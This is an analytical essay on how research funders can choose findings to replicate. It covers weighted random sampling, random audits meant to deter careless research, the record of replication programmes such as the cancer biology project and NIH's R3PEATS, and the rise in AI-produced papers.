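Suppose the pool of 1,000 contains 100 high-priority findings. The funder draws 20 of these by lot, and 10 of the other 900.

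| | High priority | Other | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Replicated | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Failed | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 5 | 1 in 90 | |
| Findings each replication represents | 5 | 90 | |
| Estimated failures in the pool | 50 | 180 | 230 |

The raw failure rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, while the weighted rate is 230 out of 1,000, or 23%. The raw rate is too high because two thirds of the replications came from a tenth of the pool, and findings in that tenth failed more often.

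The funder must also choose the 20 high-priority findings at random. If it picks the 20 that look worst, they no longer represent the other 80. It can put any findings it is determined to replicate in a separate group and replicate them all. Each of those has a selection probability of 1 and represents only itself.

Statisticians already use this kind of weighting to correct for missing studies. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) applies it to clinical trials, using registries that list both published and unpublished trials. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) shows more generally that researchers can correct published estimates once they know how the chance of publication depends on the result. In both cases, that chance is hard to estimate. A funder that picks replication targets by lottery avoids this problem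 because it sets each finding's chance of selection itself.

Some findings are impossible or far too expensive to replicate. *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies*, a plan for sports science, deals with this by defining a representative and feasible set of studies, then picking from it at random. The funder can do the same, as long as it reports that its estimate covers only the feasible findings. Giving expensive findings a tiny chance of selection is riskier. If a brain-scanning study with a 1 in 500 chance were selected and failed to replicate, that failure alone would add 50 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

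The method also doesn't work if nobody will replicate the findings that the lottery picks, as happened with SCORE. Suppose teams complete only 8 of the 10 replications from the larger group, and 2 of those fail. The estimate for the pool could then be anywhere from 23% to 41%, depending on how the two missing replications would have turned out. The funder should therefore draw only as many findings as it can afford to have replicated, and pay teams more to replicate the dull ones.

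The funder can convert the failure rate into the share of findings that are false the same way it converts a forecast. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a failure rate of 23% implies that about 15% of findings are false. With 80% power, it implies only 4%.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The 23% estimate depends almost entirely on the ten replications from the larger group. One more failure among those ten would have raised it to 32%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 14%. One more failure among the high-priority findings would have raised it by only half a percentage point.

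With 2 failures in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among the 900 findings runs from 3% to 56%. Even if exactly half of the high-priority findings would fail, the interval for the whole pool is 7% to 55%. The 40% that the weighting was meant to correct is well inside that interval. The funder also can't be sure that its high-priority findings are less reliable than the rest, because a gap this large would occur nearly one time in four if the two groups had the same failure rate.

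If the funder cared only about the overall rate, it would take about 26 of its 30 replications from the larger group, which would cut the standard error from about 11 percentage points to 7. But then it could replicate only four of the findings that matter most.

In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) raise the more basic objection that averages over very different experiments have no stable scientific meaning. When each finding is replicated only once, we can't tell from the results whether every finding has a 77% chance of replicating, or 77% of them always replicate and the rest never do. They also show that if all the replications share some condition that affects the outcome, running more of them won't remove the resulting uncertainty. With an average success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.1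 between outcomes, the standard error could never fall below 16 percentage points.

This is a strong argument against ranking fields by their replication rates. It is weaker against the funder's estimate, which only concerns how many findings on a particular list would fail in a particular kind of replication. That number exists however varied the findings are, and random selection gives an unbiased estimate of it. The warning about shared conditions still applies, because if one online panel supplied the participants for all 30 replications, an oddity of that panel could affect every result. The funder should therefore spread the work over several teams. Replicating a few findings twice would also show how often the same finding gets different results.

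### How many random picks to make

The estimate's precision depends on the number of random picks, not their share of the budget. This table uses assumed failure rates of 20% for the larger group and 50% for the high-priority findings.

| Random picks from the other 900 | Failures | 95% confidence interval for the whole pool | Cost at $75,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7% to 55% | $0.75m |
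| 20 | 4 | 10% to 44% | $1.5m |
| 50 | 10 | 14% to 35% | $3.75m |
| 100 | 20 | 16% to 31% | $7.5m |

Going from 10 random picks to 50 narrows the interval around the estimated failure rate by more than half, while the next 50 narrow it by only about 6 points. A funder that can pay for 500 replications could choose 50 at random, which is a tenth of the total and probably enough. A funder that can pay for only 20 could make five random picks a year and combine the results over a decade, or share a lottery with other funders. In both cases, all the replications have to use the same criterion for failure and have the same statistical power. A figure combined over a decade also won't show whether the failure rate changed during that time.

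The precision a funder needs depends on how it will use the estimate. With IFP's other settings unchanged, the best replication budget for the NIH is about $1 billion if 11% of findings are false and about $4 billion if half are. Replicating 20 findings drawn from the whole pool would usually be enough to distinguish between these two rates. With 90% power, about 4 replications would fail if the rate were 11%, and 10 or 11 would fail if it were 50%. If the NIH took 7 or more failures as a sign of the higher rate, it would be wrong less than 8% of the time in either case. To distinguish 11% from 15%, it would need many hundreds of replications.

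### Do random picks waste money?

Field and colleagues are partly right that random replication is inefficient, since most findings in a typical pool matter to hardly anyone. By IFP's figures, a random pick returns about 50 cents per dollar spent, compared with $1.50 for a finding at the threshold for selection. At $75,000 per replication, each random pick gives up about $75,000 in savings, and 20 of them give up $1.5 million. That is a small cost for the NIH, which could otherwise get its replication budget wrong by billions, but it would be a waste for a charity with money for 20 replications and no plans to change its budget.

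Random picks can also show whether targeting works. A funder that replicates only findings with high scores never learns how often the low-scoring ones fail, so it can't tell whether its scores or forecasts are any good.

A funder can reduce the waste by making each finding's chance of selection proportional to how much people use it. The lottery will then mostly pick findings that matter, and the raw failure rate in the sample will estimate the share of all use that rests on findings that would fail. Suppose the 100 high-priority findings account for 80% of the use. If half of them would fail, along with 20% of the others, then 44% of the use rests on findings that would fail, though they are only 23% of the pool. The 44% matters more to a funder that wants to protect decisions, and the 23% to one that wants to know how well researchers in a field do their work.

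## Using random audits to deter unreliable research

Tax authorities audit a small share of returns and rely on the risk of an audit to keep other taxpayers reasonably honest. A funder could similarly randomly select findings to replicate, as it would to estimate a failure rate, and attach consequences to the results.

### When carelessness stops paying

Suppose a researcher can save a week by not checking her data properly. On average, she will lose by doing so if

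audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain

The detection probability is the chance that an audit of careless work exposes it. If that chance is 50% and the penalty is 50 times the gain from carelessness, auditing more than 4% of findings is enough to deter it, because at 4% the expected penalty equals the gain (0.04 × 0.5 × 50 = 1). If carelessness saves a researcher a week, the penalty would have to set her back about a year, for example by making her ineligible for grants.

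This assumes that careful work always passes. If it sometimes fails, the calculation should replace the detection probability with careless work's chance of failing minus careful work's chance of failing. That difference depends heavily on what auditors can see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test on AI-produced research in which audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Audits that also used files from the research process were right 81.5% of the time. If auditors failed careful work at the same rate as they passed careless work, a penalty of 50 times the gain from carelessness would deter it at an audit rate of about 3% with the files and 27% without them. A funder that wants to audit should therefore first require researchers to keep their data, code and logs.

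The condition also assumes that researchers care about their average result, but careers often depend on being at the top. In the model in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, a laboratory loses 100 times as much from a failed replication as it gained from the original finding. Careful laboratories can then do better on average, but some careless ones are never caught, and these have the best records and the most successors. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. They found a coding error that had hidden a temporary boom in replications, but laboratories still became careless in the end.

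### A simulation of laboratory audits

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added audits to that model. The model has 100 laboratories, each with an effort level from 1 to 100. All start at 75, where a test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a positive result. At an effort of 1, that chance is 67%. Less effort also leaves time to test more hypotheses, only a tenth of which are true. A laboratory with the minimum effort therefore gets nearly nine times as many positive results as one at the starting level.

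In each cycle, the model retires an old laboratory and replaces it with a "child" of one that has many positive results. The child inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small change. Without audits, the false-positive rate reached its maximum within 800,000 cycles in 99.8% of simulations.

In the main version, auditors examine one laboratory every 75 cycles, chosen at random from those with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. The auditors know exactly how often it produces false positives and close it if it is among the worst third. The audited laboratory then raises its effort by 5 points, and so do its parent and child laboratories, whose researchers worry that they could be next.

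| Audits | Simulations that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 0.59% of papers | 18.0% |
| 1.35% of papers (main version) | 71.4% |
| 1.94% of papers | 95.0% |
| Main version, but no laboratory closes | 90.0% |
| Main version, but nobody raises their effort | 0.4% |
| Main version, but only audited laboratories raise their effort | 5.3% |
| Main version, but only parents and children raise their effort | 42.6% |
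| Main version, but all laboratories start with an effort of 50 | 0.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the assumption that audits make laboratories more careful, especially those connected to the audited one. Closing bad laboratories achieves almost nothing by itself. The simulation can't show that audits deter carelessness, because Barnett and colleagues built that response into the model. It shows that if audits do have this effect, auditing a small share of papers could be enough. Audits may still need a penalty, even though the simulation gave a good result without closures, because, as Barnett and colleagues point out, real laboratories may try harder only if a bad report could hurt them.

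When laboratories raised their effort by 1 point, every simulation avoided the collapse, but when they raised it by 10, only 9.3% did. The laboratories that improved most published so much less that careless competitors displaced them.

In the last row of the table, effort starts at 50, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of only about 7%, yet the audits never prevented the collapse. That is worrying if research is already unreliable, because a field that starts there might need far more audits.

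Barnett and colleagues also tried a more realistic audit that looks for visible mistakes, which they assumed occur in a quarter of papers with false positives. These audits, held every 200 cycles, had smaller effects on effort. False positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, though results varied widely across simulations (12.3 to 41.5 without audits and 4.2 to 34.9 with them). The 100 papers must include negative results, because in this model at least 30% of positive results are false even when every laboratory makes maximum effort.

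They estimate that auditing 1.94% of NIH-funded papers, or 1,824 papers, would cost $15.9 million a year. That is about $8,700 per paper, or a month of an auditor's salary. In their methods section, however, they allow one month for every ten papers, which would reduce the total to about $1.6 million. The higher figure seems safer for planning, and it is still far below the $137 million needed to replicate the same papers at $75,000 each. Audits cost less because they examine records and methods rather than repeat experiments.

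### Evidence from real audits

Clinical trials have the longest record of audits with consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began auditing trial data in 1977, and Glick reports in *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices* that serious deficiencies fell from 12% of trials to 6% by 1989. Trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute also improved after peer audits began. Glick, who has campaigned for data audits since the 1970s, gives no comparison group, so other changes in how companies ran trials could explain some of the decline. *Policing Research Misconduct* (2015) reports that FDA audits found flaws in 10–20% of studies but serious misconduct in only about 2%. A company that needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug has much more to lose from a bad audit than most university laboratories do.

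Evidence from university laboratories is limited. Lau, Lee and Ali (2021), in *Effectiveness of data auditing as a tool to reinforce good research data*, studied random audits at a medical school in Singapore that requires researchers to store their data in a central repository. After an audit, researchers said they followed the rules more closely. But the five audited laboratories that could be compared with five others did not deposit data any faster. The sample was tiny and the follow-up lasted three months. Researchers also had little reason to fear the audits, because the auditors gave two weeks' notice and sent their report to the head of the laboratory, who could decide whether to show it to anyone else.

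For journals, it is hard to separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of easier checking. Brodeur and colleagues could reproduce most claims from economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. Authors may have been more careful because they expected someone to check their work, or the shared files may have made reproduction easier. Rules alone seem to have little effect. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a study of 5,114 journals in which AI-assisted writing followed similar trends whether or not a journal had a policy on it.

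The best evidence comes from governments, which have varied the risk of an audit at random. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* describes a trial in 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money. Officials in some villages learned that an audit was certain, instead of the usual 4% chance. Engineers then estimated what each road had actually cost. Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, which more than justified the cost of the audits, according to *Monitoring Corruption*. But a high audit probability can't make up for weak detection and small penalties. Most of the losses continued, even though everyone in the audited villages knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found violations in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, and hardly any could have led to a prosecution.

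*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8%, mostly because officials became more afraid of legal and other consequences beyond losing votes. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that raising the annual audit risk in Brazil by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of audited money involved in procurement corruption by about 10 points, but had no detectable effect on the quality of health services. Research audits might similarly improve what auditors can document, such as data storage and reporting, without improving the ideas or measurements.

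Trials with taxpayers have produced conflicting evidence on whether the exact probability matters. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues sent letters to 20,440 firms in Uruguay. Threats of an audit increased compliance, but firms told of a higher probability did not comply more than firms told of a lower one, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In Bulgaria, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that neglect of probabilities explained little of the response to audit threats. A funder should therefore treat the 4% in the example as a rough guide. Publicising its audits may matter as much as adding a few more.

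These results carry over best to deliberate shortcuts, such as hiding an inconvenient analysis, because people who steal road money know they are doing it. A researcher who learned a bad method from her supervisor may think she is being careful, and the threat of an audit can't deter a mistake she doesn't recognise. She might correct it after reading the audit report, though, and her former students might hear about it too.

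### Objections to penalties

Scientists have long feared that auditors would punish honest mistakes. When the US Congress considered random audits of laboratory records, Davis, in *Fraud*, argued that politicians were already treating normal error as fraud. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study, concludes that audits work only if researchers understand them and take part voluntarily, and it recommends a culture in which people can report errors without punishment. But researchers who cut corners can decline a voluntary audit. A reasonable compromise is to require audits as a condition of funding, ask for corrections of honest errors, and reserve penalties for hidden analyses, missing data or repeated carelessness. The auditors would need training. *Addressing researcher fraud* warns that academics without audit experience tend to produce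 something closer to peer review than an examination of documented evidence.

Chance makes the problem worse if the audit is a replication. Suppose 10% of a careful laboratory's findings are false, compared with 40% of a careless one's. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a replication would fail for 18.5% of the careful laboratory's findings and 44% of the careless one's. A penalty of 50 times the gain from carelessness would deter it only at an audit rate above 7.8%. At that rate, careful researchers would lose nearly three quarters of that gain in expected penalties. Requiring a second failed replication before any penalty would roughly halve that loss. The rest would fall on careful researchers whose findings are false through bad luck, so auditors should also check how the researchers did the work.

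Penalties for failure could also drive researchers away from risky questions. If a tenth of the hypotheses in a field are true, 36% of positive results will be false even with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 6% if half the hypotheses are true. Two equally careful laboratories could therefore fail audits at very different rates, and the one testing less likely hypotheses might do the more valuable work. To allow for this, a funder can compare laboratories only with others in the same field, or judge them on their methods. It could also reward care in advance. *Correction to ‘Open science and modified funding lotteries’* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) reports simulations in which giving grants by lottery among proposals that met a standard of rigour reduced false discoveries without punishing anyone.

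Some objections concern who has the right to audit. In a 1993 survey by Glick and Adil Shamoo, 69% of laboratory researchers wanted guidelines for good research practice, but only 11% wanted them to be federal regulations. They preferred that scientific societies and universities write the guidelines rather than the government. Researchers might also accept audits more readily from these bodies, although a university has a reason to protect its own staff. Barnett and colleagues expect that powerful professors would contest bad reports, and suggest starting with a pilot of five to ten laboratories. The pilot would show how people react and what an audit costs, but it would be too small to show whether audits deter anyone.

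### Penalties on a producer's whole record

The gain from carelessness grows with the number of findings. A company using AI to produce 1,000 findings a year can save money by being careless with each one, so a fine for a single failed finding would hardly matter. If the penalty instead depends on the company's whole record, producing more findings also makes its carelessness easier to detect. The assumptions in the table are that a funder audits 1% of findings at random and detects carelessness in half of its audits of careless work.

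| Findings by one producer | Chance of at least one audit | Chance of being caught at least once | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the total gain from carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 20 |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 |

No funder could impose a penalty of 200 times the gain on someone with one finding. But a producer with 100 findings might well lose 2.5 times what it saved if a funder withdrew its existing funding and excluded it from the next round.

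A producer with a long record will also fail some audits by chance, so one failure shouldn't trigger such a penalty. Suppose the funder replicates ten findings from each of the careful and careless laboratories described earlier. Of the careful laboratories, 87% would fail at least one audit. A penalty only for five or more failures would hit about 2% of careful laboratories and 47% of careless ones. Longer records also helped in Barnett and colleagues' simulation. When they allowed audits of laboratories with only 25 papers, the share of simulations that avoided the collapse fell from 71.4% to 39.5%, because chance failures closed some good laboratories.

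Large producers can also overwhelm the auditors. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models peer review in which the probability of a proper check is the capacity for checking divided by the work to be checked. In the model, once checks become rare enough, researchers do best by putting all their effort into looking good. The paper therefore proposes random audits of accepted papers, for example by rerunning the code. If findings increase tenfold and the number of audits stays the same, an audit rate of 4% falls to 0.4%, and the penalty per finding would have to rise from 50 to 500 times the gain. If the penalty instead applies to a producer's whole record, it can stay at the same multiple of the producer's total gain, because a producer that makes ten times as many findings can still expect the same number of audits.

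Random audits won't deter a producer that can discard its identity. Someone who publishes 100 findings, each under a different name, can abandon any name that fails an audit. AI makes this easier. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) reports that paper mills, which sell fake papers, are expanding with generative AI, and that some AI-generated articles carry the names of real researchers who didn't write them. A funder that penalised those researchers would be punishing the victims.

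The penalty therefore has to fall on something that is hard to replace, such as a university's eligibility for grants or a company's contract. A newcomer with no institution behind it could pay a deposit and accept more frequent audits until it has built a record. If an audit catches carelessness half the time and the deposit is ten times the gain from carelessness, the funder would have to audit more than 20% of a newcomer's findings to deter it. Deposits would be hard on honest newcomers with little money, so a funder could waive them when an established institution agrees to share the penalty.

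## How replication funders have chosen their targets

Few funders have run replication programmes, and none is known to have chosen its targets with a formula such as RVCn or a value-of-information calculation. They have instead relied on citation counts, random draws, applicants' proposals, the original authors or expert panels. These methods favour different findings. Some programmes completed far fewer replications than planned.

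| Programme | Who could propose targets | Criteria | Who decided | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | Nobody | Citations and readership | The organisers, by a fixed rule | $1.3m at first | Completed 23 of 53 papers |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | Nobody | One of three common methods, and feasible | A random draw, then what laboratories could do | Private foundation grant | Valid replications of 47 experiments, out of 60 planned |
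| Dutch Replication Studies | Researchers applying for the grant | Importance of the original study | Review committee | €3m | About two dozen projects funded |
| NIH supplements | The original researchers | An active NIH grant | NIH | Up to $50,000 each | Eight awards by November 2025 |
| NIH Replication Prize | US citizens, residents and companies | Understanding, impact, clarity | Federal employees | $850,000 | 20 winning ideas, with no money to carry them out |
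| R3PEATS, May 2026 version | Outside researchers | Feasibility and impact | Steering committee and NIH | $162m, including $74m for replication centres | Advisers deferred it |
| R3PEATS, September 2026 version | No process for choosing published findings | None | Nobody | $174m | Nothing earmarked for replicating published findings |

### Choosing by rule

The Center for Open Science and the company Science Exchange began running the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology in 2013. The organisers chose the most cited and most read cancer biology papers from 2010 to 2012, leaving out clinical trials and other studies that an ordinary laboratory couldn't repeat. Nobody had to say which findings looked doubtful, so authors had little reason to feel singled out.

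The rule gave little weight to how hard each paper would be to replicate. The organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 from 23 papers. They had to ask the original authors for missing details of every experiment, and for 32% of them the authors didn't reply or were no help. Once laboratory work started, two thirds of the protocols needed changes, and the teams could make only 41% of those changes.

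The organisers had also budgeted too little. According to *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026), a critical commentary in the US magazine Reason, the project began with $1.3 million for 50 replications, or $26,000 each, but spent about $50,000 per paper. At that price, the first grant would have covered about 26 papers, even if every author had cooperated.

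The 23 completed papers are therefore a sample of influential papers whose experiments other people could finish. Authors who trust their results may be quicker to send materials, in which case the papers that dropped out would have replicated less well than the completed ones. The last results appeared in late 2021, about ten years after the original papers. By then, most of the research that would build on those papers was probably under way or finished.

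A funder that uses a citation rule should ask authors for protocols and materials, and get a price from a laboratory, before it announces its targets. It should also start with more papers than it wants to replicate. If replications are completed for 43% of the papers, as they were here, a funder that wants 20 needs to start with about 46 papers.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, funded by a private foundation called the Serrapilheira Institute, avoided some of these problems by choosing methods first. It chose three that many Brazilian laboratories already used: a test of how many cells survive a treatment, a measure of gene activity, and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. It then drew experiments at random from papers by researchers in Brazil.

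The project planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments, making 180 replications. An independent committee accepted 97 as valid, covering 47 experiments. That was only a little over half the planned number, even though the methods were familiar. A funder that needs a certain number of usable results should plan for losses both before and after the laboratory work.

The random draw suited the Brazilian project, whose aim was to measure how reliable the country's biomedical research was. Choosing methods first could also help a funder that targets important findings, because a laboratory that replicates ten of them with one technique has to learn it and buy the equipment only once.

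### Asking researchers for proposals

The Dutch Research Council was the first national research funder to offer grants for replication, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026). In 2016 it set aside €3 million for a pilot in which researchers proposed their own targets. They had to argue that the original was a "cornerstone" study, for example because it was heavily cited or had shaped policy, teaching or public debate. The council paid for reproductions as well as replications, and funded about two dozen projects over three rounds.

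Open calls solve the problem of finding someone to do the work, because applicants choose studies that interest them and that they have the skills to repeat. SCORE, by contrast, had to match papers with willing teams, and its sample was no longer random as a result. But the review committee for an open call can compare only the findings that applicants propose. It will not consider a trial that sets the dose of a common drug if no applicant wants to spend three years on a dull replication.

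IFP worries that applicants will propose replicating convenient studies that they already planned to build on. This has some merit, because a decision depends on each of those findings. The money is wasted only if the laboratory would have repeated the experiment and made the result public without a grant. IFP's complaint that grants are slow is harder to answer, because a traditional grant takes 8 to 20 months from application to award, and a replication loses value during that time.

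Researchers who carried out some of the Dutch projects later wrote that they often had to improve on the original study, even if this meant departing from its protocol. A funder that insists on an exact copy could pay to repeat a known flaw, so it would do better to let applicants propose changes.

The NIH went further than an open call and had researchers put forward their own work. It offered supplements to existing grants to pay for replicating something the grant holder had done. NIH's *Funded Research* listed eight of these supplements in November 2025. Three were for projects in its Common Fund, which pays for programmes that cut across the agency, and five were for other grant holders, who were to use an independent contractor. At IFP's figure of $50,000 per supplement, the eight would have cost at most $400,000. NIH chose Emory University as a replication centre for the initiative.

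IFP thinks that relying on researchers to volunteer their own findings may steer money away from influential and doubtful ones. A researcher who suspects that her result is wrong has little reason to volunteer it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 findings are false, and researchers volunteer 10% of the true findings but only 2% of the false ones. The funder would receive 76 nominations, 6 of them (8%) false. If it replicated 20 of the 76, it could expect to test one or two false findings, compared with six if it chose 20 at random from all 1,000. The bias would be weaker if researchers couldn't tell which of their findings are false, but nobody has measured how well they can.

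In return, the replicators get an author who wants to help, which the cancer biology teams often lacked. Self-nomination also makes sense for two of the eight supplements. One was for repeating a gene-editing treatment for liver disease in monkeys, and the other was for checking tests that detect unintended cuts by gene-editing tools. Anyone planning to try such treatments on patients would want independent confirmation first, however confident the inventors were. For most other purposes, a funder should let outsiders nominate findings and make cooperation with replicators a condition of its grants.

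NIH invited outsiders to nominate research for its Replication Prize, which closed in December 2025. Nearly any adult US citizen or permanent resident could enter, as could US companies. Under the rules in NIH's *Replication Prize*, judges from federal agencies gave each idea up to 10 points for understanding of the research question, 10 for potential impact and 5 for clarity. The rules suggested areas of ongoing debate as possible topics but set aside no points for doubt about the original result, cost or feasibility. A well-written proposal to repeat an undisputed finding could therefore have scored as highly as one to repeat a doubtful finding.

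Most of the prize money, up to $750,000, was for 15 teams that had already made replication part of their routine. The prize offered at most $5,000 for each of the 20 winning ideas, or $100,000 in total, and didn't pay anyone to carry them out.

NIH (2026) announced the winners on 13 May. One winner proposed retesting, at several sites, the popular claim that eating only at certain hours improves metabolism. Another wanted to replicate ARRIVE, a trial of elective induction of labour, to see whether inductions worsen childbirth outcomes by straining hospital capacity. Many of the others wanted to make a method more consistent, such as growing miniature brain tissue or sampling the bacteria in people's mouths. These may be good projects, but developing a standard way to grow brain tissue can't contradict an earlier finding, so it isn't a replication by Nosek and Errington's definition.

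The entry form probably led entrants to describe areas of research, because it asked for a research question and a list of papers, with no more than two from any one team. A funder that wants a list of targets should ask for one finding, stated in a single sentence, the reason for doubting it, and the name of someone who will act on the replication's result.

### The dispute over replication centres

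NIH's R3PEATS programme ("Rigor, Replicability, and Reproducibility to Promote Excellence, Accuracy, and Translation in Science") was supposed to be much bigger. The January 2026 version of *R3PEATS* proposed spending $175 million over five years, including $100 million for replication centres. NIH institutes and outside researchers would suggest high-impact studies, and a steering committee would review and rank them.

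NIH took the plan to its Council of Councils, an advisory board made up largely of outside researchers. *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026) records several objections. Karen Johnston, a neurologist, thought the centres would replicate the work of only a select few groups. She added that scientists already know how to do rigorous work, but that cost and a lack of academic credit keep them from replicating. Jennifer Manly, a neuropsychologist, wanted more attention to the rigour of original studies and an account of what NIH's earlier efforts had achieved. Russell Van Gelder, an ophthalmologist, suggested using AI to find replications of landmark studies buried in other papers, which would be a cheap first step for any funder. The council agreed that the plan wasn't ready and did not vote.

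In May, NIH presented a new version, described in its *R3PEATS*, which would have cost $161.71 million. Four replication centres would receive $74.4 million of that, enough for about 990 replications at IFP's figure of $75,000 each, or 330 if three laboratories repeated every study. Outside researchers would identify candidate targets. The steering committee would judge their feasibility and potential for high or broad impact, and would choose among them with NIH. Small additional awards would let other laboratories replicate a study and then extend it.

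The written criteria again didn't consider whether a finding was in doubt, so the committee could have picked influential findings that everyone rightly believed. The review process was also weak, because the award holders, including the replication centres, would nominate the members of the committee that reviewed the centres' projects, though NIH would have to approve the nominees. But the centres had to define success and failure for each experiment in advance, which would have prevented some arguments afterwards.

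The council still disliked the plan. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reported in *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026) that members feared it would concentrate replication in a few institutions and make NIH the arbiter of which findings are strong or weak. Reason quotes other worries from the minutes, including that replications might "re-adjudicate established science" and discourage innovative research. The council voted to defer the proposal, according to Neely's *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* (2026).

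The agenda in NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026) scheduled a vote on a third version for 10 September, and NIH announced the programme later that month. It will now spend $174 million over five years, but Reason's breakdown of the budget includes no replication centres and no money earmarked for replicating published findings. The largest items are $45 million for several teams to study the same question in different ways, $44.75 million for "network and community", and $42.4 million for "grassroots rigor projects". Some of these teams may well replicate something, but R3PEATS currently has no rule for choosing which published findings to replicate because it has no budget line for replicating them. Its whole budget, about $35 million a year, is a twentieth of what IFP thinks NIH could usefully spend on replication alone.

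Reason explains this by saying that NIH asked its grantees whether it should check their work, and they said no. Self-interest may have played a part, but the January minutes also include criticisms that a supporter of replication could make, such as that the plans for changing incentives were vague and that lessons from earlier programmes were missing.

Somebody or something has to choose the targets when there is money for only a few hundred replications. The fear of leaving that choice to a small group is reasonable, and NIH could have limited the committee's discretion with a published rule. For example, outside researchers could nominate findings, the committee could remove those that nobody doubted or that were infeasible to replicate, and a lottery could pick from the rest, weighted by how much each finding was expected to be used. Authors would then have less reason to see selection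 as an accusation. The worry about discouraging innovation is strongest if a failed replication harms the original researcher's chances of funding, and none of the published versions proposed that.

### How replicating researchers choose

Open calls leave the first choice to applicants, so it matters how researchers pick their targets. In a 2023 study, Pittelkow and colleagues listed possible considerations and surveyed psychologists who had already chosen something to replicate. They added what they learned to the list and sent it to people who knew the subject, who commented over several rounds until they largely agreed. This produced the checklist that Pittelkow and colleagues now prefer to a formula.

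Replicators care a great deal about feasibility but seldom mention it in their published reports. They tend to explain why the target was worth replicating and leave out the more important studies that they couldn't afford or lacked the equipment to repeat.

A funder can recover some of this information by asking each applicant to name two or three other findings they considered and explain why they rejected them. If many applicants reject the same important finding because it needs a costly scanner, the funder could pay for the scanner time. The checklist would also make applications easier to compare, although experts agreeing on what to consider doesn't show that using the checklist leads to better targets.

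### Letting scientists bid for replications

None of these programmes made good use of researchers' private doubts about findings in their field. IFP points out that doctoral students and junior researchers who have tried to build on a new result often know that it is shaky. It suggests drawing out this knowledge by giving scientists votes or money to put towards findings they want replicated. Laboratories would then compete to do the work, which could lower the price.

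Suppose NIH gave 500 researchers $2,000 each to allocate. That $1 million would pay for 13 replications at $75,000 each. Each replication would need the full allowances of 38 researchers, which is plausible for a famous result in cancer research. In a specialty with ten laboratories and one allowance in each, researchers could raise only $20,000 even if they all agreed. Bounties therefore favour doubtful findings in large fields. A funder could correct for this by adding its own money to bids from small fields.

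Bidders might also use their money to target a rival or an unpopular conclusion. Asking each bidder for a reason and passing it to the replicators anonymously would discourage the worst of this while protecting a student who doubts her supervisor's result.

IFP also considers regranting, in which NIH would give part of the budget to outside organisations that can choose targets and pay laboratories faster. Experts would still pick the targets, and NIH would need several organisations because no single one would know every field. IFP's preferred programme combines some way for scientists to signal their doubts with a fast way to pay laboratories.

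### Why nobody has used a formula

Of these programmes, the Cancer Biology project came closest to using a formal score. It ranked papers by citations and readership, which measured their influence but not how doubtful their findings were. The Replication Prize had a points system, but the points reflected judges' opinions. The value-of-information pilots at SWOG and in Britain covered proposals for new research, and the committees mostly kept to their own judgement.

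Funders have had some good reasons not to rely on formulas. RVCn's inventors don't yet recommend using it, and a full value-of-information model takes more work than a $75,000 replication may justify. But a funder can test a formula while leaving the decisions to its committee. It could score every nomination before the committee meets, hide the scores from the members, and let them choose as usual. It would then also replicate a few findings chosen at random from the nominations they rejected. Several years later, it could check whether the formula's scores or the committee's choices had better identified the findings whose replication changed what someone did.

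## Setting priorities when AI systems produce most findings

Setting priorities by citation scores, expert forecasts or committees depends on findings arriving slowly enough for someone to consider each one. AI systems can now take a study from question to finished paper in a few hours. A funder facing thousands of such papers needs to know how often their findings hold up, and whether it can learn anything about the rest by checking a few.

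### How much AI systems produce

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and names AI tools as one cause of the increase. The previous doubling had taken eight years. On 1 October arXiv began limiting how many papers each person could submit, but that month's total rose to a record 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). These totals don't show how much of the work AI did, and many of the papers are mathematics or theory rather than empirical findings.

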